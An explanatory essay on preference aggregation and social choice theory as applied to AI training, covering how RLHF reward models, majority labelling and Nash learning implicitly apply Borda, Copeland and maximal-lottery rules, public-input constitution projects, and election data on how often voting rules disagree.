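The designer who used moral theories to choose a response to the fasting request also faced a regress. She was unsure which theory was correct, and then unsure whether to combine the theories using the weighted sum, the parliament or the Nash method. She could assign credences to those methods, but she would then need another method to combine them. Philosophers such as Andrew Sepielli have worked on this problem under the name of normative uncertainty.

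Sometimes the uncertainty shrinks at each step. Suppose a designer has equal credence in two theories, which score a response 2 and 8. The weighted sum gives it 5. The Nash method, with a starting point of 0, gives it the square root of 2 × 8, which is 4. If she also has equal credence in the two methods, she can apply both to the scores 5 and 4, which gives 4.5 and about 4.47. Both methods then give about 4.486 in the next round. She never has to decide which method is right, because their scores converge as she repeats the process.

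Philip Trammell has proved that this kind of convergence happens under fairly general conditions. The scores must have a common scale at every level, which is a demanding requirement, as the comparison of moral theories showed. The methods must also bring the scores closer together. If the designer is unsure whether to trust the lowest score or the highest, the two methods give 2 and 8 in every round.

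Christian Tarsney argues instead that the regress stops at a foundation, because at least one principle applies to people whether or not they believe it. He thinks the best candidate is a principle of rationality that requires people to act in line with their own beliefs about what they ought to do.

Both solutions are easier for one person than for a group. The designer's calculation ends because she has one set of credences. A second person with different credences in the two methods could get a different score from the same steps, and the calculation doesn't determine how much weight each person should get. Under Tarsney's principle, each person should act on her own beliefs, but the disagreement arose because those beliefs differ.

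### Stopping and being right to stop

A group can end the regress of deciding by making its voting rule hard to amend, by collecting people's views about rules in advance and counting them as Dietrich proposes, or by checking whether every rule on an agreed list leads to the same response. A developer could use any of these methods for the essay, but each requires the group to settle something beforehand, such as an amendment rule, a premise about whose judgments count, or the list itself.

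None of these results ends the regress of justification for everyone. Consistency alone can't end it, because among the rules Koray's theorem covers, only dictatorships always select themselves. The other results can offer a conditional justification. If all 100 people accept the list of rules and those rules converge, none of them has grounds to complain about which rule the developer used. Someone who never accepted the list still has grounds to complain, and another vote will answer her complaint only if she accepts the rule used in that vote.

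## The aggregation rules that AI training already applies

Training a model on people's preferences applies an aggregation rule, even if nobody picked one. The developer shows people pairs of answers, asks which is better and trains the model on their choices. People will disagree about some pairs, and training has to turn their conflicting choices into a single model. A developer that cannot justify any voting rule to everyone therefore cannot avoid the problem this way, although the process looks more like measurement than voting. In their June 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues work out which rules the standard training methods apply.

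### How a reward model combines comparisons

The most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has four steps:

1. A language model writes several answers to the same request.
2. People look at the answers two at a time and choose the better one.
3. A reward model, which is a learned scoring function, gives each answer a number that helps to predict those choices.
4. The developer trains the language model to write answers with high scores, while limiting how far it moves from its starting version.

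Step 3 usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns two scores into a probability. If answers y and z have scores r(y) and r(z), the probability that a person prefers y is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

The formula used in training converts the gap between two answers' scores into the probability that a person will prefer the higher-scored one. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. Training sets the scores to make people's actual choices as likely as possible. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the formula assumes that each answer has a hidden strength and that people's choices are a noisy reflection of it. This assumption is sensible when people are checking an answer for factual errors, but it also means that the formula treats disagreement about values as noise.

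Halpern and colleagues show that in an ideal case, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score, the model ranks the answers in exactly the order of their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score here is the chance that a random person prefers it to a randomly drawn candidate, where drawing the same answer counts as a tie.

At the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual win rate, because otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so the answers that win more often must have higher scores. Ernst Zermelo published the equation matching predicted to actual win rates in 1929, in a paper on calculating tournament results.

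The 100-person profile with three winners illustrates the theorem. The model can write the one-sided essay (A), write it with the opposing case (B), or decline (C). Suppose the developer samples all three responses equally often.

| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% (tie) | 44% | 49% | 47.7% | −0.09 |
| B | 56% | 50% (tie) | 49% | 51.7% | 0.07 |
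| C | 51% | 51% | 50% (tie) | 50.7% | 0.03 |

The reward model ranks B first, although C beats B head to head. Its scores imply that 51 per cent of people prefer B to C, when only 49 per cent do. This happens because B's large win over A raises B's score, and the model uses that same score to compare B with C.

This result depends on how often the developer samples each response. B does 5 points better than C when compared with A (56 to 51), but 1 point worse when compared with B (50 to 51) or with C (49 to 50). If A makes up a share *a* of the samples, B's lead over C is 5a − (1 − a) = 6a − 1 points, which is positive only if *a* is more than one sixth. With the same human preferences, B therefore wins if A is a third of the samples, and C wins if A is a tenth.

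A sampling setting therefore determines whether the assistant learns to favour writing both sides or declining. The model's earlier training also matters, because a model that has already learned to avoid one-sided essays will rarely write one, and declining may then get the highest score for that reason alone.

### Other methods and other winners

Some developers ask several people about each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues explain that a reward model trained on these labels follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. C wins both of its contests, so it now comes first no matter how often the developer samples A.

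But this requires each label to reflect the majority of the whole population. If three randomly chosen people label each pair, their majority prefers C to B only 51.5 per cent of the time, and B to A 59 per cent of the time. Over many such labels, with equal sampling, B comes first again. So the number of people who label each pair, which a developer might set to save money, can also change the winner.

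Nash learning from human feedback does not give each answer a single score. It trains a model against rival versions of itself, aiming for a way of answering that no rival can beat more than half the time. For a single request with a fixed list of answers, and without any pull towards the starting model, the result is a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities for the answers that no other set would beat on average in a head-to-head vote. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (Brandl and Brandt, 2021) notes that a Condorcet winner gets a probability of 100 per cent, so here the model always declines.

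The methods also differ for the earlier 23 voters, whose majorities form a cycle.

| Training method | Voting rule | 100-person profile | 23 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, individual choices, equal sampling | Borda | B | C |
| Reward model, majority labels | Copeland | C | Three-way tie |
| Nash learning | Maximal lottery | C | A 27%, B 64%, C 9% |

The lottery does not share outcomes with minorities among the 100 people. C wins each contest by 51 to 49, so it gets every answer, and A, the first choice of 44 people, gets none.

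Brandl and Brandt show that a group can approximate a maximal lottery without anyone collecting rankings or calculating a winner. An urn contains balls labelled with the options. In each round, a random voter draws two balls, relabels the one she likes less to match the other, and puts both back. The option she prefers wins that round. Occasionally, someone gives a random ball a random label so that no option disappears for good. With enough balls and very rare random changes, the share of rounds each option wins over many rounds is close to its probability in a maximal lottery.

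Whoever wrote the instructions for this process chose a voting rule, although it may look as if nobody did. If the instructions instead had each voter relabel one random ball with her favourite option, the urn would settle near 44 per cent A, 26 per cent B and 30 per cent C.

Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the scores are still there implicitly, so the aggregation problem remains. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes more generally that every such training objective "implicitly defines a collective decision rule".

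A developer looking for a technical reason to prefer one of these rules might consider a result by Gölz and colleagues, which Halpern and colleagues report. It concerns people's average satisfaction, which is hard to infer from comparisons because they don't record how much each person cares. The result assumes that each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and compares the best possible average with the average a method achieves in the worst case. When people's choices closely track their preferences, Nash learning does about as well as any method can with one anonymous comparison per person, while a reward model can do at least twice as badly.

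This is a good argument for Nash learning if the goal is average satisfaction, but someone who cares about equality may want a different goal. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are the same, but an egalitarian would choose the first. One comparison per person isn't enough to distinguish these two answers. Two comparisons per person are enough, under fairly mild conditions, so a developer that collects only one has ruled out some goals before training begins.

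### Near-copies and the measure of similarity

Because a reward model ranks answers by Borda score, adding near-copies of answers can change its results, as it did in ordinary voting. With one sample each of answers A, B and C, A makes up a third of the samples and B wins. If the developer adds two rewordings of B and two of C, A's share falls to one seventh and C wins.

Exact copies are easy to merge, but answers that differ only slightly are harder to handle. Procaccia and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, weight each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other candidate, so answers in a crowded area get less weight. They prove that adding a near-copy then has little effect on the scores if people's preferences change gradually between similar answers.

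However, the developer has to choose how to measure similarity. Suppose it places the responses on a line according to how useful they are for persuasion, with A at 0, B at 0.5 and C at 1. The part of the line closest to A runs from 0 to 0.25, so A gets 25 per cent of the weight and B wins. A measure based on wording might put B at 0.2, because A and B contain the same essay. A's weight would then fall to 10 per cent and C would win.

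People who disagree about the essay could easily disagree about how similar A and B are, too. Someone who objects to advocacy sees B as close to A, while someone who wants readers to hear both sides sees them as very different. Nash learning avoids part of the problem, since exact copies of one option don't affect the others' chances. But near-copies can still change the lottery, however similar they are.

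### Limits of the reward model and the pull of the starting model

So far we have assumed that the reward model can give each answer any score. A real reward model has to score answers it has never seen, so it relies on features that many answers share. Halpern and colleagues report that, as a result, it can score one answer above another that everyone prefers.

Suppose a reward model scores answers only by their length, and everyone prefers a 1,000-word answer to a 100-word answer, and the 100-word answer to a 200-word one. The lengths differ most in the comparisons with the 1,000-word answer, so the best fit gives longer answers higher scores. The model therefore ranks the 200-word answer above the 100-word one, even though everyone prefers the 100-word one. No real reward model is this crude, and the clearest proof that this can happen covers only models that add up fixed features, but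 later work extends the result to richer models. The Borda rule would never produce this ranking, so even a developer that chose the Borda rule might end up with a model that doesn't follow it.

Step 4 adds another influence. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its starting version. In the ideal case, the trained model gives answer y a probability proportional to

p(y) × e^(β × r(y))

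where p(y) is the answer's probability in the starting model and β is how strongly training pursues high scores. Suppose the starting model writes A 20 per cent of the time, writes B 20 per cent and declines 60 per cent. With the fitted scores from the essay example and a β of 10, the trained model still declines 63 per cent of the time and writes B only 31 per cent, although B has the highest score. If β is 50, it writes B 71 per cent of the time, declines 29 per cent and almost never writes A.

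The starting model works rather like the disagreement point in bargaining. People who already like how it behaves lose little if training is weak. Strong training weakens this advantage, but it also turns a tiny difference in scores into a large difference in behaviour, and minority views can almost disappear. The developer has to choose β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. This penalty is also a standard part of Nash learning.

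### What developers did when they asked the public

Some developers have asked the public about general rules as well as individual answers. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) aimed to train a model on principles chosen by a sample of 1,002 American adults. The researchers, from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, matched the sample to the population by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and statements they thought irrelevant or unsuitable, which left 275.

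To choose among these, the researchers divided the participants into two groups by voting pattern. They scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of one group that agreed with it by the estimated share of the other. A statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 80 per cent in the other would score 0.72, just below the lowest score among the statements selected, which was about 0.723.

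The product is meant to protect minorities, and it does make it hard to adopt a statement that one group dislikes. It also gives both groups equal influence regardless of size, and the score depends on the number of groups. A statement with 88 per cent support in every group scores 0.77 with two groups, which meets the cut-off, but only 0.68 with three, which does not. The researchers set the cut-off to keep the public's 95 most widely supported ideas, because Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas.

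Huang and colleagues list these decisions, and they merged similar statements by hand so that repetition would not give an idea extra weight. The new model showed less social bias than a model trained on the existing constitution, and did about as well in mathematics and language. This is good evidence that public input can change a model without making it less capable, but it doesn't show that the product was the right rule. Training with written principles also still used a reward model. As Conitzer and colleagues explain, in this kind of training an AI compares answers using the principles, and those comparisons then train the reward model.

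OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a different approach. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 requests and ranked four possible answers per request. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's rulebook. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. The main disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

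Researchers and an AI system then looked for changes to the rulebook that would reduce the disagreements. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest, which gave the company a final veto. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the proposed changes matched what they meant. The 80 per cent figure also calls for some caution, because the model that interpreted the rulebook had already learned from human preference data. A different model might have interpreted the rules differently and produced a different figure.

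Later efforts have relied on smaller groups. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic consulted more than a dozen outside reviewers, as well as a California judge and a Vatican official, about Claude's constitution. Anthropic wrote the document, so it decided how much weight to give their comments. Law professor Jonathan Zittrain, one of the reviewers, noted that the company openly says its constitution does not flow "from the governed".

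*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans. After three months of training, the council would choose three constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, researchers and petitioners, and the government would require its AI contractors to adopt one of the three. This would give ordinary people much more power than commenting on a company's draft, but the council would need a rule for choosing the constitutions.

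### What the published documents say about neutrality

Developers claim less neutrality for their written rules than one might expect. The Model Spec's default of serving any point on the opinion spectrum treats requests from different political sides alike, but it is not a promise that the answers will benefit all sides equally. OpenAI itself cites this rule as one that people could interpret in many ways and so rank answers differently.

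Claude's constitution has openly substantive aims. In it, Anthropic hopes to help AI models "embody the best in humanity" and, in a passage quoted by the Harvard Gazette, asks for "deep and genuine care for users' overall flourishing". A perfectionist could easily accept these aims, but someone who thinks a developer should not act on any view of the good life would ask who decides what flourishing is.

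The documents also differ on whether AI systems' own interests should count. Microsoft published a code of conduct for its AI in September 2026 that rejects AI welfare and legal personhood, while Anthropic's constitution describes Claude's moral status as "deeply uncertain". Neither company can stay neutral by saying nothing, because if AI systems did have interests, ignoring those interests would exclude them from the aggregation.

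Even a principle of neutrality needs interpretation. The public's constitution in the study by Huang and colleagues emphasized objectivity and impartiality more than Anthropic's did. The model trained on it more often declined to give opinions on political questions. But when asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained at length why the landing was real, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution refused to answer. Both habits fit the principle as long as the model can tell which questions have an objective answer, but people often disagree about which questions do.

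### Personal models as a way out

A developer could try to avoid aggregation by giving people different models. In the 100-person profile, 44 people would get an assistant that writes the essay, 26 would get one that adds the opposing case, and 30 would get one that declines. Everyone would get their first choice, which no single response can achieve. For things like tone, length or crude jokes in private, this is probably the best answer to the regress argument, because each person can decide for themselves, as they do with a phone's nudity filter.

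Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to account for disagreement among people when training AI. Developers can train a reward model for each group of like-minded people, or a set of models that together reproduce the disagreements in the data. They can also adapt a model to each user. Most users provide too little feedback to train a model from scratch, so the system fills the gaps with patterns it has learned from other people. New users have given no feedback, so the developer has to choose one default for all of them.

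A developer that can offer only a few models has to choose which ones. Suppose it can offer the 100 people two of the three responses, and each person uses the one she prefers. Offering A and C gives 74 people their first choice. Offering B and C, the two responses with the highest Borda scores, gives only 56 people their first choice, because it leaves out the 44 who prefer A. Frazier's council would face the same problem with its three constitutions.

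The more serious difficulty is that many preferences concern other people's assistants. Someone who thinks a system used by millions should not write advocacy gains little from a personal model that declines her own requests, because she wanted to stop the system writing advocacy for other people. A developer that counts only her preferences about her own use has decided that her preferences about other people's use don't matter, much as giving Lewd and Prude the right to choose their own reading leaves out what each wants the other to read.

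That may be the right decision for an essay that a student uses to practise for a debate. It is harder to defend for the landlord's threatening letter, because the tenant's own choice of model does not protect her. Even users may need limits, because a model that always agrees with them could narrow what they read and reinforce what they already believe. OpenAI accepts that personalisation should have limits and wants those limits to reflect a wide range of views.

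Those boundaries apply to everyone, so people who disagree about them need a common decision. If 60 people would forbid the assistant from writing one-sided essays for accounts that post in bulk and 40 would allow it, no set of personal models can satisfy them all. The developer has to combine their views or decide for them, and setting no limit means siding with the 40.

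## How often rules disagree and whether people agree on rules

The regress argument has little practical importance if most sensible rules give the same result, or if people who disagree about assisted dying still agree on a rule for settling it. Both are questions of fact, and most of the evidence comes from elections, which only partly resemble AI training.

### One profile, many rankings

Saari, in *Mathematics and Voting*, gives an example with 11 voters. Three rank the options A, B, C, two rank them A, C, B, two rank them B, C, A, and four rank them C, B, A. Suppose a rule gives 1 point for first place, *w* points for second place, where *w* is between 0 and 1, and nothing for last place. On this scale, *w* is 0 under plurality and 1/2 under the Borda rule. A then gets 5 points, B gets 2 + 7*w* and C gets 4 + 4*w*.

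| Points for second place (*w*) | Group's ranking |
|---|---|
| Less than 1/4 | A, C, B |
| Between 1/4 and 3/7 | C, A, B |
| Between 3/7 and 2/3 | C, B, A |
| More than 2/3 | B, C, A |

Any of the three can win, depending on how many points a second place earns. Saari proved that with *n* candidates a single profile can produce up to (*n* − 1) × (*n* − 1)! different rankings without ties, where (*n* − 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n* − 1. With three candidates the limit is 4, as in the table. With ten it is 9 × 362,880, or about 3.3 million, nine tenths of all possible rankings. *Millions of Election Outcomes from a Single Profile* is an earlier paper on the subject.

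The theorem shows that such profiles exist, but not how common they are. Saari and Tataru estimated how often the rule matters when a large electorate is, on average, evenly divided among the six possible rankings of three candidates. In 69 per cent of these close contests, changing *w* can change the group's ranking, though some of those changes only swap second and third place. On a similar assumption, plurality, the Borda rule and anti-plurality do not all pick the same winner about 46 per cent of the time.

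### Riker's conclusion and Mackie's reply

In *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, Mackie (2009) sets out Riker's argument in *Liberalism against Populism* (1982) that the results of voting are arbitrary and that nobody can tell from them what the voters really wanted. Riker pointed to conflicts between rules, to cycles that let whoever sets the order of the votes decide the result, and to voters who misreport their preferences. He still valued elections because they let people remove officials, but he denied that there was anything correct about the voters' choice to do so.

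If Riker was right, a developer's claim that "our users prefer B" reflects its voting rule as much as its users' preferences.

Saari used similar mathematics but concluded that plurality was at fault, not voting in general. He showed that under plurality a candidate who would lose to every rival head to head can still finish first among three, and that the Borda rule is the only positional rule that prevents this. His argument favours the Borda rule over others, though, and supporters of pairwise comparison would dispute it.

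Mackie's reply to Riker is mostly empirical. He argues that the common rules diverge in contrived examples but tend to agree when applied to real voters' preferences, and that cycles among large electorates are absent or trivial. Earlier estimates made cycles look common because they assumed that every ranking was equally likely. Mackie says this assumption makes cycles as likely as they can be, and that the slightest departure from it makes them rarer as the number of voters grows. Both claims are too strong, since a large population whose leanings form a cycle will almost always produce one. But real people live in the same world and share many concerns, so their rankings are unlikely to be spread so evenly.

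Mackie accepts that disputes over dividing a fixed amount are different. Suppose three school networks have to share nine topics in an AI tutor. A split of 5, 4 and 0 loses to one of 0, 5 and 4, because the second and third networks both gain. That split loses to 4, 0 and 5, which loses to 5, 4 and 0. He notes that some legislatures settle such disputes stably by giving everyone a share, perhaps because their members care about fairness.

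### What real ballots show

Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, looked for Condorcet winners in nearly 24,000 real votes.

| Type of vote | Number | With a Condorcet winner | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ranked-choice elections | 538 | 99.63% | 2 |
| Scottish elections | 1,070 | 98.69% | 14 |
| Internet polls | 22,309 | 73.62% | About 5,900 |

The elections support Mackie. If all rankings were equally likely, about 9 per cent of large three-candidate elections would have no Condorcet winner. The actual figure is around 1 per cent, even though many of these elections had more than three candidates. The internet polls are much less reassuring. Some of them may have had so few voters that ties were likely, but they also suggest that results from public elections do not apply to every kind of vote.

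The rules can disagree even when there is a Condorcet winner. Both of the main essay profiles had one, and in each, three rules chose three different responses. So the table shows that cycles are rare, which is only part of what Mackie claimed.

McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*, looked for a more serious kind of disagreement, in which instant run-off elects the candidate whom another rule ranks last. They reduced 1,854 elections from Australia, Scotland and the United States to three candidates each. Instant run-off elected the candidate ranked last by the Borda rule in between 4 and 60 of them, depending on how the Borda rule scores candidates whom a voter leaves unranked. The higher figure is only 3.2 per cent of the elections, and 57 of those 60 cases came from Scotland, where most contests elect several people at once and the reduction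 to three candidates is rather artificial. These figures leave out milder disagreements, in which two rules pick different winners but neither picks the candidate the other ranks last.

McCune and Wilson also ran computer simulations, in which bad results became common only when voters were extremely polarised. In some of their models, instant run-off elected the candidate with the lowest total utility more than 20 per cent of the time. The typical cause was a "center squeeze", in which instant run-off first eliminates a compromise candidate who would beat either rival head to head, because she has the fewest first choices. The same thing happened to B, the essay with the opposing case, in the first essay profile.

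In a close election, the winner can depend on the details of the voting rule. In a 2021 race for the Minneapolis city council, Arab had 3,236 first choices when three candidates remained, Worlobah had 2,879 and Gordon had 2,800. Instant run-off eliminated Gordon, and Worlobah then beat Arab by 4,056 votes to 4,037. Plurality would have elected Arab. The head-to-head results formed a cycle, so there was no Condorcet winner. Under the Borda rule, Arab comes first if unranked candidates get no points, but last if each of them gets 1 point, the same as a second choice.

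*Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) describes a contest in which 269 write-in votes changed the winner. Resnick led on first choices with 9,977, followed by Manigo with 8,176 and Hutchinson with 8,147. A run-off between the top two would have elected Resnick. Instant run-off eliminated the write-in candidates first, and their supporters' next choices put Hutchinson ahead of Manigo and into the final count, which he won. The paper adds that these two rules rarely produce different winners in real elections.

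People who agree on a rule may still need to choose a version of it. Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, applied five versions of the Borda rule to 421 elections. All five picked the same winner in 384 of them, or 91 per cent. In the other 37, the winner depended on the version, so even unanimous agreement to use "the Borda rule" would not have settled the result.

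### Why an assistant may be a harder case

Elections give a developer some reason to be optimistic, but there are several reasons to expect more disagreement between rules in AI training.

One factor in how often rules disagree is the number of options. McCune and Wilson point out that real elections rarely have more than three candidates with a serious chance of winning, but a language model can produce ten different answers to one request. Saari thinks that in a close contest between more than five candidates, changing the positional rule is almost certain to change the ranking.

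Mackie thinks results can vary more in a legislature than in the electorate that chose it, because legislators are fewer and less diverse. The people who compare a model's answers may also be a small group, and a developer often asks only a few of them about each pair of answers.

Rules probably disagree most on polarised questions, as McCune and Wilson's simulations suggest, and these are the questions on which people most want a fair procedure. When OpenAI compared people's rankings with its rulebook, the disagreements were mainly about subjects such as political and sexual content. If rules agree on 99 per cent of requests but disagree on those about assisted dying, abortion and religion, the overall figure will not reassure people who care about those subjects.

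An assistant also makes far more decisions than an electorate does. If two rules disagree 1 per cent of the time, they would disagree about once in 400 years in a town that elects a mayor every four years. For an assistant that receives a million contested requests a day, they would disagree 10,000 times a day. Many of these disagreements would be of the same type, so the same people might lose repeatedly.

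A developer could measure how often rules disagree by applying several of them to the same human comparisons and counting how often the preferred answer changes. It could then publish the figure for each subject. If the rules nearly always agreed about cooking and programming, the developer could choose a rule for those subjects based on cost and concentrate on justifying its choice where the rules disagree.

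### Do experts agree on a voting rule?

Laslier (2011), in *And the loser is... Plurality Voting*, reports that 22 specialists at a 2010 workshop in Normandy voted on which rule would be best for electing the mayor of their town. Each specialist could approve any number of 18 rules, and they approved between three and four on average.

Approval voting won with 15 approvals and was the only rule that more than half of the voters supported. Instant run-off got 10, the Copeland rule 9 and the Borda rule 4. Plurality, which many countries use to elect their parliaments, got none.

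The specialists held the vote using approval voting. Somebody suggested it and nobody proposed anything else, so the regress of deciding how to decide ended almost at once. Laslier thinks nobody objected partly because most of the specialists saw advantages in several rules. Approval voting was also the practical choice, since ranking 18 rules would have taken too long.

Approval voting therefore won under its own rule, but the result did not depend much on how Laslier counted the ballots. If each specialist had split one vote equally among the rules they approved, approval voting would still have come first, with 5.14 of the 22 votes against 3.24 for Copeland and 2.67 for instant run-off. That is a clear lead, though approval voting's share is less than a quarter of the votes.

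The specialists agreed much more about which rule to reject. In the 100-person essay profile, rejecting plurality removes the only one of the three rules that picks A, the full essay, but it does not help a designer choose between B, which the Borda rule picks, and C, which the Copeland rule picks. Some of the specialists' other disagreements would seldom change the winner. The Copeland rule and Kemeny's rule, which was also on the list, both elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, so they would have agreed in at least 98 per cent of the public elections that Todd and Volić studied.

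The vote was small and informal. Some specialists were thinking of a large electorate and others of a committee, and a few campaigned for particular rules. Most had nothing to gain from the result, which may make agreement easier than it would be among people with a stake.

Ordinary people may not share the specialists' assumptions. Mackie cites experiments in which almost all participants rejected Arrow's independence condition in concrete cases. If that is typical, a developer could give up independence without upsetting many users, and Arrow's theorem would be less of an obstacle than it seems. But the developer would still have to choose among the rules that violate independence.

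### Interests and the veil of ignorance

People with something at stake often favour the rule that helps them. In the United Kingdom's 2011 referendum on replacing plurality with instant run-off, the Liberal Democrats, who expected to gain seats, campaigned for the change, and the Conservatives, who expected to lose them, campaigned against it. This fits the idea that parties support rules out of self-interest, but a party that keeps losing under a rule may also sincerely come to think the rule is unfair. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to assign people's interests at random.

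Weidinger and colleagues did this in five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant played a game in which four group members harvested trees with help from an AI assistant. The other three members were computer programs, although most participants didn't know this. The researchers randomly gave each participant a field with many trees or few, and promised a bigger bonus for a larger harvest. The participant then chose whether the assistant should help the members with the worst fields or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best fields. Some participants chose this principle before learning which field they had, and the others chose afterwards.

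In four of the five studies, people who chose without knowing their field were significantly more likely to help the worst-off. In the second study, with 890 participants, their odds of doing so were 2.6 times as high, which would turn an even split into about 72 to 28.

The researchers then randomly assigned people new fields and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. The most revealing answers came from participants who would now get a smaller harvest if they kept the principle.

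| Original choice in the second study | Kept it after choosing behind the veil | Kept it after choosing with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Help the worst-off | 66% | 30% |
| Collect as many trees as possible | 29% | 33% |

Choosing behind the veil seems to have made people more likely to stick with their choice, but only if they had chosen to help the worst-off. People who had chosen the largest harvest mostly abandoned it when it stopped benefiting them, whether or not they had chosen it behind the veil.

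The results also bear on the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi about why anyone behind a veil would protect the worst-off. In the first study, attitudes to risk accounted for only 6.5 per cent of the variation in people's choices behind the veil, and political views for even less. Whether people mentioned fairness when they explained their choice accounted for 51 per cent. This suggests that people did not choose mainly out of caution. But they gave their explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice made for other reasons.

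In the fifth study, the researchers showed people charts of the same outcomes but called the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of describing them in words. The veil then had no significant effect on the choice. So even behind a veil, whoever writes the descriptions may influence what people choose.

The experiment is encouraging for disputes about who benefits from an AI system. If people on the left and right choose similar principles when they don't know their own position, a developer could ask users to choose general rules before they know how those rules will affect them. The experiment is less relevant to the essay on assisted dying because, unlike Rawls's veil, its veil hid only which field people had, not their moral beliefs. A person who thinks assisted dying is murder would still think so behind it. The studies also offered only two principles and small payments, and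 the three largest recruited people living in the United Kingdom, so results could differ with other principles, larger payments or people in other countries.

### How people want AI systems to get their values

Another survey asked 1,000 people in the United States how someone should choose the instructions for a very capable AI system. It described three systems: a personal assistant, a government adviser and a robot employee. For each one, people rated five sources of instructions:

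- whatever the company that built the system wants;
- the preferences of a wide range of people, whom the AI would ask;
- the values of the people using it;
- what those users would want if they had a very long time to think;
- the action that the AI believes will have the best outcome for society.

Letting the company decide did very badly, especially on the question of which system people would trust. Following the users' values did well for the assistant but not for the government adviser, which suggests that people distinguish private choices from ones that affect everybody. The last option did best overall.

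These answers give a developer a reason not to rely on its own authority. They are less useful for choosing a procedure, because "the best outcome for society" can mean almost anything. Supporters and opponents of assisted dying can each expect a wise AI to agree with them. The researchers make a similar point about religion. Believers of different faiths might all let God settle a moral dispute because each expects God to be on their side, but their agreement could disappear as soon as they heard the answer.

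People completed the survey before ChatGPT was released, so their views may have changed. Researchers could test agreement better by showing people the results of each procedure in several real cases and then asking whether they still supported that procedure.

If a later survey found that nearly everyone supported one procedure even after seeing its results, the developer could adopt it, and the practical dispute would mostly be over. The procedure still would not be neutral. In a town where everyone belongs to the same church, for example, people might vote unanimously to let the clergy decide what the assistant says about assisted dying, but the decision would still rest on that church's values. A newcomer with a different religion could accept that the vote was unanimous and still object to the procedure.

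### Whether losers accept the result

The political scientist Peter Esaiasson and his colleagues ran many experiments to test whether people who lose will accept the result if the procedure was fair, as a developer may hope. They found that a fair procedure makes people more willing to accept a decision, but that getting the outcome they wanted matters far more.

This finding only describes what people accept, so the 40 people who lost the vote on the essay might still be wrong to reject a fair result. But it does mean that a developer should not expect a better voting rule to satisfy most of the losers. Whether the losers keep complaining also isn't strong evidence of whether the rule was fair.

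Losers may also care about their chances next time. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in 1983 that voting cycles help keep democracies stable, because people who lose on an issue can still hope to win later. Mackie replies that this hope is worth little. If cycles let any minority win, the results are arbitrary and most people will resent them. If cycles only move the result around among moderate options, people with extreme views still have almost no chance of winning.

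Mackie thinks there are better reasons for losers to be patient. People change their minds when policies fail or circumstances change, and most people belong to several groups that disagree about different things, so an opponent on one issue may be an ally on a later one. Neither reason applies to the 40 people who lose all ten decisions to the same 60. They have no allies among the 60, and each loss is more evidence that they will lose the next decision.
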